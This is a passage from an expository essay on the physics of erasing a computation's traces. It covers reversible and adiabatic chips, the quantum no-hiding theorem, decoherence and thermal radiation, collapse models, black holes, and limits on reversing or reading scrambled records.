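If the machine skips the copying stage, the inputs 1 and 1 take the registers from 1100 to 1110 and back to 1100, and nobody outside learns anything from the run. If any object outside the container ended up in a state that depended on w, it would hold information about w, and the undo would not be perfect. A computation that leaves no trace of its result is therefore of no use to anyone outside. If the computation includes an observer, a perfect undo also returns the observer's memory of the result to blank.

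The operator still knows that the program ran, and the start command remains in any log that recorded it. Bennett's method cannot remove these traces because it reverses only the steps inside the machine.

The clock can reveal part of the result. If the machine starts undoing the computation as soon as the program finishes, the total time is about twice the program's running time, which may depend on the data. To prevent this leak, the operator can fix the number of steps in advance and have the machine idle if the program finishes early.

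The power supply is harder to deal with. The circuit simulations in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) have to include data-dependent loading, because the values in a reversible circuit affect the load it places on its supply. Even if all the charge comes back, the supply has responded to the computation. To bring D to 0, the operator would have to restore the supply to its idle state as exactly as they restore the registers.

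### Chips that recycle their energy

A logically reversible program can still produce a lot of heat. On an ordinary chip, writing a 1 connects a small capacitor to a supply at a fixed voltage V. The sudden rush of charge turns ½CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance, and stores another ½CV² in the capacitor. That stored energy also becomes heat when the capacitor is drained to write a 0.

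An *adiabatic* circuit raises and lowers the supply voltage gradually, so the charge never crosses a large voltage drop. If each ramp lasts a time τ, much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC, the circuit loses only about CV² × RC/τ of energy per ramp, so doubling τ halves the loss. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, has calculated exactly how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed. Many slow chips can do the same work as a few fast ones while using less energy overall.

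The charge can return to the supply only through a path in the circuit, and according to *RENESIS* (2026), that path exists only if the circuit uncomputes its state. Uncomputing therefore makes it possible to recover the energy as well as the memory. The paper describes a design tool that turns ordinary circuits into reversible adiabatic ones and compares the energy they recover with the extra wiring and uncomputing they need.

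Vaire built a prototype chip called Ice River and tested it in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works for Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings back and forth like a pendulum.

Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures such chips by their recovery factor, the energy the logic uses per cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a chip with factor F recovers a share 1 − 1/F of its energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in EE Times, gives Ice River a factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors. The adder therefore recovers 29%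 of its energy, close to the 30% reported in Science News, and the array recovers 44%. Before the chip arrived, simulations had predicted 50%, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple.

A recovery factor of 1.41 is far from leaving no heat, which would require an infinite factor. Bérut and colleagues estimated in 2012 that an ordinary logic operation uses 1,000 times the Landauer bound. If so, a factor of 1.41 lowers this to about 700 times, and reaching the bound would require a factor of 1,000. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the company's early silicon as proof of concept.

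Simulated circuits do better. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), adiabatic circuits used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones, though only at lower speeds and higher supply voltages. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

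He blames the inductors, the coils that store the energy between cycles, for losing too much of it. He proposes a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in less space. He calculates that one layer could serve a chip the size of Horse Ridge, a small chip that controls quantum processors at 4 kelvin and gives off at most 165 milliwatts. A high-end AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

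No known law of physics sets a minimum heat for a reversible operation, so engineers may keep improving on these figures. For now, though, undoing a program would warm the surroundings more than leaving it alone. On a chip with Ice River's recovery factor of 1.41, a forward pass releases 71% of the heat of the same run on an ordinary chip. If the backward pass releases as much, the total is 142%. The factor would have to exceed 2 for the two passes together to release less heat than one ordinary run.

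## What do the surroundings record?

On existing chips, resetting a program's data releases heat, and so does uncomputing it. That heat can carry a record of what produced it. Under the no-hiding theorem of quantum mechanics, a quantum state that disappears completely from the system that held it remains in the surroundings.

### Where a vanished quantum state goes

A qubit can be in a superposition α0 + β1, where α and β determine the probabilities of reading 0 or 1 and how the two alternatives interfere. If a process leaves the qubit in the same final state whatever α and β were, the original superposition must end up intact in the rest of the world, as Braunstein and Pati (2007) prove in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*. Their no-hiding theorem covers erasure, randomization, thermalization and any other process with this effect.

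The proof assumes that the container and everything else together evolve unitarily.

1. Call the original state ψ. The final state of the whole can always be written as a sum of matched pairs, √p₁ k₁A₁ + √p₂ k₂A₂ and so on. The k's are perfectly distinguishable states of the container, the A's are perfectly distinguishable states of everything else, and the p's are probabilities.
2. The container ends in the same state whatever ψ was, so the p's and k's cannot depend on ψ. Only the A's can.
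3. Quantum evolution is linear. If ψ leads to A₁(ψ) and another state φ leads to A₁(φ), then αψ + βφ leads to αA₁(ψ) + βA₁(φ), and likewise for the other A's.
4. The A's must stay perfectly distinguishable for every α and β. If ψ and φ are themselves perfectly distinguishable, this is possible only if each A for ψ is also perfectly distinguishable from each A for φ.
5. The rest of the world therefore has a separate state for every combination of pair number and input. An operation on the rest alone can rearrange Aₙ(ψ) into a label n and the state ψ itself. Since ψ is the same in every term, it has no correlation with the container.

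Real processes hide a state imperfectly, so Braunstein and Pati also prove a version of their theorem that allows for errors. They suppose the input is entangled with a reference system elsewhere, meaning the two share a joint state that neither has alone. Perfect hiding would leave the container and the reference uncorrelated. If the actual result has a distinguishability of at most D from that ideal, the final state of the whole has an overlap of at least 1 − D (1 − ε/2 in their notation) with a state that obeys the theorem perfectly. With D = 0.01, the actual state would pass a test for the perfect one at least 98% of the time. The bound holds for systems of any size.

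Classical information can be hidden entirely in the correlation between two systems, but no process can hide an arbitrary quantum state this way. In the one-time pad, a cipher from 1917, the sender flips each bit of a message wherever a random key has a 1. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the encoded string 1101. The encoded string and the key each look random, and the message exists only in the correlation between them.

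This limits what the theorem implies for an ordinary computer, whose memory cells hold either 0 or 1. Suppose a process turns a 0 into the joint state 00 + 11 of the container and its surroundings, and a 1 into 00 − 11. In both cases, the container and the surroundings each look like a random bit on their own, and only a joint measurement can tell the two states apart. This is consistent with the theorem because the process does not hide superpositions of 0 and 1. "Ran" and "idle" are also two alternatives, so the theorem does not rule out the difference between them lying partly in correlations between the container and its surroundings.

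Even a fully hidden quantum state may be hard to locate, because the surroundings have many parts. Braunstein and Pati give the example of quantum teleportation, which transfers a state using shared entanglement and an ordinary message. At one stage, the sender's system, the message and the receiver's system each look completely random, but any two of them together hold the whole state. Similarly, an inspector who examined only the air or only the light around a container could find nothing.

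Under the related no-deleting theorem, which Pati and Braunstein proved in *Impossibility of deleting an unknown quantum state* (2000), no process can turn one of two photons with the same unknown polarization into a standard blank while preserving the other. Unlike a classical program, which can cancel one copy of a value against another, an operator with a spare copy of an unknown quantum state can only move it elsewhere.

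### A test on three nuclei

In *Experimental test of quantum no-hiding theorem*, Samal, Pati and Kumar (2010) carried out a hiding process by nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses radio pulses to control atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. Their three qubits were the nuclei of a hydrogen, a fluorine and a carbon atom in one kind of molecule. The hydrogen nucleus served as the container, and the other two as its surroundings.

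The team set the hydrogen nucleus to a chosen state and put the fluorine and carbon nuclei in a fixed state. A joint operation then changed the hydrogen nucleus in one of four ways, depending on the state of the other two, and left it completely random. The team then applied three logic gates to the fluorine and carbon nuclei alone. The chosen state reappeared in the carbon nucleus, and the hydrogen and fluorine nuclei ended in the same joint state whatever state the team had chosen.

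The team tested 325 input states and saw the expected pattern. For three of them, they compared the complete output state with theory and found that the entries differed by about 2% on average and 5% at most. *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) repeats the test on different hardware.

In *Quantum no-hiding theorem experimentally confirmed for first time* (2011), Pati explains that nobody can test the no-deleting theorem in this way, because it concerns an operation that quantum theory forbids. Researchers can, however, perform a hiding process and then look for the missing state. The no-hiding theorem follows mathematically from quantum theory, so failing to find the state would have meant either that the team controlled the nuclei poorly or that quantum theory was wrong. The surroundings in the experiment were only two nuclei in a known starting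 state, and the team knew which operation had hidden the input. The result therefore gives little indication of how easily the state could be found around a real computer, though it confirms where the state goes.

### How one fact becomes many records

An object in a superposition of two places can produce an interference pattern, as overlapping waves do. If the object emits or scatters a photon whose state depends on where the object is, the photon records the object's position. The interference then fades in measurements of the object alone. This fading, called decoherence, happens whether or not anyone looks at the photon.

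Hackermüller, Hornberger and colleagues (2004), in *Decoherence of matter waves by thermal emission of radiation*, showed that an object's own heat can have this effect. They sent molecules of 70 carbon atoms through three gold gratings, which produced an interference pattern with a contrast of 47%. When they heated the molecules with a laser before the gratings, the contrast fell to 29% at 3 watts, to 7% at 6 watts and to zero at 10.5 watts. The hot molecules emitted visible photons with wavelengths short enough to reveal each molecule's path. One or two such photons per molecule were enough to halve the contrast, in good agreement with theory.

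The physicist Wojciech Zurek added that surroundings usually hold many copies of the same fact. He calls this framework quantum Darwinism. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (2010), Riedel and Zurek model a grain of dust 1 micrometre across in sunlight. They divide the scattered photons into groups, each just large enough to reveal nearly everything about which of two places the grain is in. After one microsecond, there are about 100 million groups. The number grows in proportion to time, and the photons keep their records as they fly away. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) calls this spreading cloud of copies a photohalo.

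The number of copies depends on which directions the light comes from. If it comes equally from every direction, the model gives no redundant copies, although the grain still decoheres. The photons' directions are already completely random, so a small group of them can't register anything new. Riedel and Zurek consider perfectly uniform light very unnatural and expect ordinary uneven light to reduce the number of copies only modestly.

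Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, built a small version from 12 qubits. Two qubits in a superposition of 00 and 11 served as the object, and the other ten stood for photons. As the number of "photons" grew from two to six to ten, the states the team reconstructed for the pair clustered more tightly around 00 and 11. Two observers with separate groups of "photons" would then agree on which it was. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) also lists experiments with photons and trapped ions that detected such redundant records.

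Once a memory has been erased, the records that matter are those of what it used to hold. Zurek's definition of redundancy measures how well the surroundings match an object's current state, but a thoroughly wiped memory no longer matches any record of its past contents. In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) makes the same point with dinosaur fossils, which are evidence that dinosaurs existed, not that they exist now. He redefines redundancy in terms of past events and finds it in a wider range of systems than the standard models cover. He also warns that many copies of a record can exist without being easy to read.

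A bit leaves a record outside a computer only if it changes something that crosses the case. Sunlight falls on the case, not on the charge in a memory cell, so neither model implies that the surroundings hold 100 million copies of every bit.

### What a sealed box still lets out

Every object above absolute zero emits heat radiation, in an amount that depends on its temperature. A photon from a perfectly black surface has an average energy of 2.70 kT (Alonso-Serrano and Visser, 2015, *On burning a lump of coal*). Suppose a desktop machine in a room at 300 K has a black case with a surface of one square metre. The case radiates 459 watts, or 4.1 × 10²² photons per second, and absorbs nearly as much power from the room.

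If a program warms the case by 1 K, the case emits about 4 × 10²⁰ extra photons every second. The count's standard deviation is about 2.4 × 10¹¹, so the excess is nearly two billion standard deviations. Once the case has cooled, an inspector who examines only the container may find no sign of the warming, but the extra photons have already escaped into the surroundings.

The table shows the effect of cooling the case. The last column gives the warming that would shift the average number of photons emitted in one second by one standard deviation. With that much warming, an inspector who caught every photon and knew the idle average exactly could guess whether the case had warmed and be right 69% of the time.

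| Temperature of the case | Photons per second | Warming that shifts the count by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 4.1 × 10²² | 0.6 billionths of a kelvin |
| 77 K | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 billionths of a kelvin |
| 4 K | 9.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5 billionths of a kelvin |

Cooling removes almost all the photons but does little to hide a change in temperature, because the random variation in their number also shrinks. Cooling works better for very small objects. *Quantum interference of clusters and molecules* (2011) estimates that particles of up to a billion atomic mass units could avoid decoherence from these photons if they and their vacuum chamber were cold enough. A 10-kilogram computer is about 6 × 10¹⁸ times heavier than the largest of those particles.

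Heat radiation can also carry far more information than the temperature of its source. Alonso-Serrano and Visser calculate an average entropy of 3.9 bits per photon. The photons that the room-temperature case emits in one second therefore have about 1.6 × 10²³ bits of entropy, 20 billion times the capacity of a terabyte disk. In standard quantum physics, even burning an encyclopaedia is a unitary process, which means it preserves information. The spectrum of the light shows little more than the temperature of the fire, and the rest of the information is in correlations among the photons. These figures measure capacity, and no one knows how much of it a given program would use.

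A computer's moving parts shake the whole machine. If a disk drive moves one gram of metal by 2 centimetres, a 10-kilogram machine floating in space recoils by 2 micrometres. If the machine sits on a desk, some of the push goes into the desk and then the building, where it spreads as sound and finally as heat. An operator can reduce this with springs, a vacuum and a machine that has no moving parts.

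Gravity is different because nothing can shield it completely. *Black Holes, Entanglement and Decoherence* (Satishchandran, 2025) describes an experimenter who has blocked every ordinary disturbance around a mass in a superposition of two places. An adversary can still release a test mass nearby, and its acceleration will depend on where the first mass is. For a computer, the effect is minute. A battery-powered machine that uses 100 watts for an hour becomes 4 billionths of a gram lighter once the heat escapes. Its pull on an object one metre away weakens by about 3 × 10⁻²² metres per second squared. The same energy is enough to produce 3 × 10²⁵ room-temperature photons, so the heat would be easier to detect than the change in gravity, even with extraordinary instruments.

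A field that reaches outside need not leave a lasting record. Danielson, Satishchandran and Wald (2022), in *Black Holes Decohere Quantum Superpositions*, consider a charged particle in a superposition of two places, each with its own electric field. If the experimenter brings the two parts back together slowly enough, the fields also come back together and the interference returns in full. For an electron split across one metre, this means taking much longer than a billionth of a second. Only radiation, or some other object that has responded to the field, keeps a record. Similarly, a reversible computer that retraced its steps slowly could restore its fields along with its data.

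Radiation that has left is harder to deal with. Light that escapes through a window is 300,000 kilometres away after a second, and nothing that an operator sends after it can catch up. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) contrasts this with entanglement in a large apparatus, which someone could in principle undo. Decoherence is final when the records leave an observer's causal diamond, the region that the observer can both affect and receive signals from. (Whether anyone could gather or reverse the records that stay within reach is a separate question.)

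### If the wave function really collapses

All of this assumes that evolution is always unitary. Walleghem writes in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) that physicists have so far found no fundamental limit on where quantum theory applies. But the theory does not explain why measuring a superposition gives a single result. Some physicists propose that superpositions really do collapse at random, and much faster for large objects. Different superpositions could then collapse to the same state, permanently erasing the information that distinguished them.

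Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years. At that rate, an object with 10²⁴ particles would undergo about 100 million collapses per second. In later versions of the theory, collapse also jostles charged particles, which should make them emit faint X-rays.

*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for these X-rays using a dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The team found no significant excess. In the theory of continuous spontaneous localization, the amount of radiation depends on the collapse rate divided by the square of a characteristic distance. The experiment limits this ratio to 0.003 per second per square metre, about 135 times lower than the previous best limit. The values that Ghirardi,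 Rimini and Weber proposed give 0.01, so the result rules them out for the standard version of the theory.

Another theory, the Diósi-Penrose model, links collapse to gravity. It treats each particle's mass as smeared over a distance R₀, and a smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the limits on R₀. One natural choice for R₀ is the distance over which a nucleus spreads in a germanium crystal, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. A 2021 experiment excluded this value by showing that R₀ must exceed 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, and XENONnT has since raised the lower limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

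Both limits assume random noise that is equally strong at all frequencies. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) calculates that if the noise fades above about 10¹² hertz, the XENONnT limit on continuous spontaneous localization becomes about 2 × 10¹⁴ times weaker. Curceanu and colleagues add that these searches have not tested Penrose's own proposal, because it predicts only how long a superposition should last and includes no mechanism that would produce radiation.

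If quantum collapse is a real physical process, then information is sometimes lost, but this would hardly help an operator erase the traces of a computation. Collapse turns a superposition of large objects into one definite arrangement, and ordinary records, such as a log entry or a warm wall, are already definite. The operator also could not direct the collapses at unwanted records.

### Black holes

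Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole slowly evaporates by giving off radiation whose state does not depend on what fell in. If the hole disappears completely, the information about that matter seems to disappear too. Some physicists suggested that the information survives in correlations between the radiation and the hole's interior, like a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Braunstein and Pati's theorem rules this out for quantum states. Braunstein and Pati conclude that either unitary evolution or Hawking's description of the radiation fails, even for very large black holes.

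Physicists disagree about whether information that falls into a black hole survives. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 53% of respondents thought it survives, in the radiation or in a remnant of the hole, and 22% thought it is lost forever. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), which had 1,675 respondents, 54% thought it survives.

Black holes can also take in information about objects that stay outside them. Danielson and colleagues show that if part of a charged particle's superposition moves near a black hole, some radiation enters the hole however slowly the particle moves. Bringing the parts back together then no longer fully restores the interference. The effect is negligible on Earth. Even if the Sun were a black hole, it would take about 10⁴³ years to destroy the superposition of an electron split across one metre in a laboratory here.

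Dropping a used computer into a black hole might destroy the information in its memory, if the 22% are right, but it would not affect the light and heat the computer had already given off.

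## Could scattered traces be gathered or reversed?

An inspector can use a record in the surroundings only if someone can collect and read it. To remove the record, an operator has to send the scattered heat, light and vibration back the way they came. Neither can retrieve light that has escaped into space, but much of a computer's heat first goes into the nearby air and walls.

### Reversing every molecule

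In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann tried to show from Newton's laws that the entropy of an isolated gas increases. Josef Loschmidt objected that those laws work equally well backwards, so if someone reversed every molecule's velocity at the same moment, the gas would retrace its path and its entropy would fall. Boltzmann is rumoured to have replied, "Go ahead and reverse them" (Garner and Vedral, 2018, *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility*).

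Reversing the motion of a gas is hard partly because collisions magnify errors. An air molecule collides about 7 billion times a second. If molecules behave like hard balls, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path by roughly 200. An error of 10⁻²⁰ of a molecule's width grows to more than the whole width after nine collisions, which take just over a billionth of a second. After that, the molecules no longer repeat their original collisions in reverse, and the gas stops retracing its path.

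An experimenter can make some systems retrace their steps without knowing the state of each particle. In the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn described in 1950, a radio pulse sets atomic nuclei turning in step in a magnetic field, and together they give off a signal. The field is slightly uneven, so some nuclei turn faster than others and the signal fades. If one nucleus turns 1,000,000 times a second and another 1,000,010 times, the faster one is a quarter of a turn ahead after 0.025 seconds. A second pulse then flips both nuclei, which puts the faster one a quarter of a turn behind. It catches up in another 0.025 seconds, and the signal returns.

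The second pulse cancels only differences in precession rate that stay constant. If a passing molecule changes a nucleus's rate partway through, that nucleus ends up out of phase with the others. More nuclei are disturbed this way during a longer wait, so the echo is weaker.

*Efficient Inversion of Unknown Unitary Operations with Structured Hamiltonians* (Mo, Lin and Wang, 2025) proves a general result based on the same principle. An isolated system evolves for a time t by the operation U = e^(−iHt), where H is the sum of all its interactions. Suppose some simple operation V reverses the sign of every interaction. Performing V, letting the system evolve for a further time t, and performing V again then undoes U. This requires knowing what kinds of interaction are present, but not how strong they are. In a 10-qubit system, the method can reverse up to 524,288 interactions of unknown strength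 at once.

Whether there is a pulse V that reverses every interaction depends on the pattern of interactions. In one common model of magnetism, V must alternate between two operations from each qubit to the next. This is possible in a chain or in a ring of six qubits, but in a ring of five, two neighbours would get the same operation. No known pulse would reverse every interaction among the molecules, walls and light in a room.

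### Keeping track of everything

Without such a pulse, an operator might try to track every motion from the start and then reverse each one. Garner and Vedral ask how large an object anyone could track this way, even with the whole visible universe as a computer.

They use the holographic principle, under which the information that fits in a region is proportional to its surface area. On this count, an object of radius r needs up to (r/l)² bits to describe it, where l is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. They assume that each bit could change once every Planck time, t_P, which is about 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Tracking the object for a time t then takes (t/t_P)(r/l)² bits. A visible universe of radius R can hold (R/l)² bits, so

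r ≤ R√(t_P/t).

If R is about 10²⁶ metres and t is 13.8 billion years (4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds), r is about 15 microns. Garner and Vedral give a limit on the order of ten microns. The same rounded values give a looser limit for shorter times, about 2 metres for a year and 10 kilometres for one second.

The tracking computer must be reversible to track objects of these sizes. If it has to reset its bits, each reset dissipates at least the Landauer bound at the temperature of empty space. Garner and Vedral calculate that the largest object such a computer could track for the age of the universe has a radius of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, far smaller than a proton.

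The bound's main weakness is its assumption that the operator must track everything at the Planck scale. Nothing in a warm room is known to depend on such detail, and Garner and Vedral accept that less precision would allow larger objects. Suppose the operator records 100 bits for every collision in a room containing 50 cubic metres of air. This takes roughly 4 × 10³⁸ bits per second, a tiny fraction of the 10¹²² bits that their universe can hold. The task is still hopeless far below that limit, because the records would fill about 5 × 10²⁵ terabyte disks every second.

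The bound also assumes that the object has a fixed size, but traces spread. If the operator has to track everywhere light from the container could have reached, the region's radius grows by 300 kilometres every millisecond, and the region passes the limit after about one millisecond. The spin echo shows that reversal does not always require tracking, so the bound applies only when it does.

### Undoing an unknown process

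An operator can uncompute a program because its steps are known, but does not know everything that affected the escaping heat, including the exact shape of the walls, each draught and every photon that came in through the window. An operator can undo a quantum process without knowing what it does by running that same process several times between other operations.

*Reversing Unknown Qubit-Unitary Operation, Deterministically and Exactly* (Yoshida, Soeda and Murao, 2023) presents a circuit that exactly reverses any unknown process on one qubit, using four runs of the process. The best possible average fidelity, where 1 is a perfect reversal, is 0.5 with one run, 0.75 with two and 0.933 with three. The four-run circuit also leaves extra qubits in a state that depends on the process, but a fifth run removes this new trace.

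The number of runs needed rises with the system's dimension d, the number of perfectly distinguishable states it can have. A system of n qubits has d = 2ⁿ. *Quantum Advantage in Reversing Unknown Unitary Evolutions* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method that works for any dimension and takes about (π/2)d² runs when d is large.

| Qubits | Dimension d | Runs needed by this method | Time at one run per nanosecond |
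|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 nanoseconds |
| 3 | 8 | 103 | 103 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.6 million | 1.6 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 63 trillion years |

No general method can do much better. *Analytical lower bound on query complexity for transformations of unknown unitary operations* (2024) established limits for exact reversal, and Chen, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Approximation does not help in quantum unitary time-reversal*, proved that the number of runs must grow as d² even if the operator accepts a constant error. In their proof, an operator reverses the process using m runs, then runs it forwards once more. If the reversal worked, the system should be back where it started. But the fidelity of the result, averaged over all possible processes, can be at most (m + 1)/d². For 50 qubits, it would be below a trillionth even after a billion billion runs.

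Restoring only one measurable property can take fewer runs. In *Structure, Optimality, and Symmetry in Shadow Unitary Inversion*, Zhen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that restoring the statistics of a yes-or-no measurement takes at least d/k − 1 runs, where d is the total number of distinguishable states and k is the number that give the rarer answer. If only one state gives that answer, 50 qubits require at least 10¹⁵ runs. If the states divide evenly between the two answers, the lower bound is one run, although the best exact method known for a single qubit takes three.

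These limits apply when the operator knows nothing about the process. Partial knowledge can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Mo and colleagues give a three-qubit example that takes 5 runs instead of 103. Air has structure too, since its molecules interact mainly with their neighbours. But every method here assumes that the operator can repeat the same process on demand, and nobody can do that with a room full of air.

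### Reading a scrambled record

An inspector only needs to read what the air holds, not put the air back. If they know exactly how the surroundings scrambled a record and have all the pieces, they can recover it by running the process backwards. *Floquet circuits inspired by holographic matrix models* (2026) considers what happens when some pieces are missing. Thorough scrambling then helps, because it spreads the record over the whole system. If a two-qubit record spreads over 100 qubits that otherwise began in a known state, an inspector should be able to lose up to 49 of them and still recover it. If 51 are missing, the inspector can learn nothing about the record from the remaining 49, though someone holding the missing 51 could recover it.

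The inspector also has to know which piece is which. *Microscopic Side Information Controls Ordered Hayden–Preskill Recovery* (2026) finds that losing the position labels of the collected pieces changes how many pieces the inspector needs, even when the scrambling is the same. In the Hayden–Preskill thought experiment, someone throws a diary into a black hole and an observer tries to read it from the radiation. Bang, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Hayden–Preskill recovery at finite temperature on a quantum processor*, study a version in which recovery works well only in attempts that pass a check. Both the chance of passing and the accuracy of recovery rise in proportion to the temperature.

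Reading the record is much harder for an inspector who does not know the scrambling process. Suppose n qubits of the surroundings end up in one state if the computation runs and in another if the machine sits idle, and an operation U then scrambles them. If U is chosen at random from all reversible operations, both states look completely random to someone who has no access to U, so D = 0. However, truly random operations are unrealistic because the number of steps they take grows exponentially with n.

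A *pseudorandom unitary* is an operation that depends on a secret key. It is much shorter than a truly random unitary, but no feasible experiment can distinguish the two. If the original states are feasible to prepare, it hides the record from any inspector limited to feasible experiments, because an inspector who could still tell "ran" from "idle" could use the same test to distinguish the pseudorandom unitary from a random one. Someone with the key could still read the record. An inspector who could repeat the same scrambling might also be able to read it, by preparing a fresh "ran" state, scrambling it and comparing it with the scrambled record.

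Ma and Huang (2024) proved in *How to Construct Random Unitaries* that pseudorandom unitaries exist if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, even for a quantum computer. Their construction applies a random operation from a fairly simple family, flips the signs of some of the state's components and then shuffles all 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings. If the flips and shuffles are truly random, an observer who uses the operation m times can distinguish it from a truly random unitary with an advantage over guessing of only about m²/2ⁿ. For 100 qubits and a billion uses, this is less than a trillionth.

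*How to Build Pseudorandom Unitaries in Microcrypt* (2026) gives evidence that such operations could exist even if every function of that kind were easy to invert. The evidence comes from an idealized setting in which every party can consult the same random function.

Scrambling of this kind can be quick. *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang, 2024) compares quantum circuits with ordinary reversible ones. In a line of 1,000 ordinary bits, where each gate acts on neighbours, changing the first bit affects at most a quarter of the outputs until the circuit is about 250 layers deep, and an observer can easily see that the rest have not changed. A quantum circuit on n qubits can look random with far fewer layers, growing only as a power of log n. It hides the information in properties that the observer's measurement almost certainly disturbs instead of revealing.

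An observer who can also run the process backwards can detect otherwise hidden features, such as connections between distant qubits. A circuit must spread information across the whole system to look random even to this observer. *Strong random unitaries and fast scrambling* (Schuster, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that about log n layers are enough for n qubits if any two can interact. The result assumes that solving equations with small errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. *Strong unitary designs in optimal depth and space* (2026) reaches the same speed by repeatedly pairing qubits at random and applying a random operation to each pair, but its guarantee covers only a limited number of uses.

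### Why ordinary air is not a perfect scrambler

Collisions in a gas resemble random pairings, except that a gas obeys fixed laws that conserve energy. *Random unitaries from Hamiltonian dynamics* (Cui, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) proves that this constraint keeps the evolution from being pseudorandom, however long it lasts, if each interaction involves only a few particles and the laws do not change with time.

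Their test starts with two copies of a simple random state. The observer lets both evolve in the same way, then makes the same randomly chosen measurement on a few particles in each. The starting state's energy usually differs from the average, and this deviation must persist somewhere in the interactions. The two results therefore agree slightly more often than they would after truly random scrambling. Repeating the test a feasible number of times reveals the difference. Cui and colleagues show that evolution can be pseudorandom if each interaction involves somewhat more than log n particles, but such interactions are uncommon in nature.

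Scrambling cannot hide the total energy that a computer's run added to a room. A thermometer may detect it without any unscrambling. Finer details, such as which program ran, could still be unreadable if the air scrambled everything except the energy.

Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Random unitaries that conserve energy*, asked when a feasible process can look completely random except that it conserves energy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they found that this is possible in some systems and impossible in others, and proved that no algorithm can decide every case. Whether it is possible in naturally occurring systems remains open. So nobody has shown that the air in a room hides an old record from every feasible inspection, though a real inspector would also have to collect the air and know its exact history.

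### Do traces fix the past?

Philosophers have argued about how much would have to change for an event to leave no trace. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis tried to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. He imagined that President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, an example Dorr (2006) discusses in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. A tiny violation of natural law, or "small miracle", in Nixon's brain would have been enough to make him press it. A second small miracle could have stopped the signal in the wire, but Nixon would still have left a fingerprint on the button, a click on the tape recording and light carrying the image of his finger out of the window. Removing all these independent traces would take a large miracle.

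Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, replied that a small miracle is sometimes enough. In Elga's example, someone cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and it is cooked by 8:05. If we change the exact state of the world at 8:05 very slightly and apply the laws of physics backwards, the egg almost certainly does not return to its shell, because that would require the same delicate coordination as Loschmidt's reversal. Instead, as we go back in time, its entropy rises and it cools and decays. In the normal order of time, this is a history in which nobody cracked an egg and a cold, rotten egg in the pan became warm and fresh. A small miracle at 8:05 then makes this world match ours exactly from that moment on.

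In Elga's example, the traces exist but the event never happened. An operator who has run a program has the opposite task of removing the traces of something that did happen, and Lewis is right that this requires changing a great many separate things. Elga's point matters more to the inspector, who can infer what happened from traces only by also assuming something about how the world began.

The philosopher David Albert supplies that assumption with the "past hypothesis", the claim that the universe started in a state of very low entropy. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, calls Albert's account the most influential explanation of why later events depend on earlier ones. Albert treats the hypothesis as a law and holds it fixed when asking what would have happened if events had been different. This rules out histories in which eggs uncook themselves, but it explains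 one difference between past and future by assuming another, the low-entropy start.

The inspector in the run-or-idle test similarly assumes that an idle room will behave as idle rooms normally do. In principle, enough heat in such a room could concentrate by chance to warm a teaspoon of water by 1 °C. The probability of this at any given moment is about e^(−8 × 10¹⁸), so an inspector who finds warm water can ignore that explanation.

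## What if the undone computation was an observer?

A perfect undo blanks the memory of any observer inside the computation. If the observer has seen only ordinary, definite data, this is no different from undoing any other computation. But if the observer has measured a quantum superposition, it is unclear whether there was ever a single definite result to forget.

### Wigner's friend

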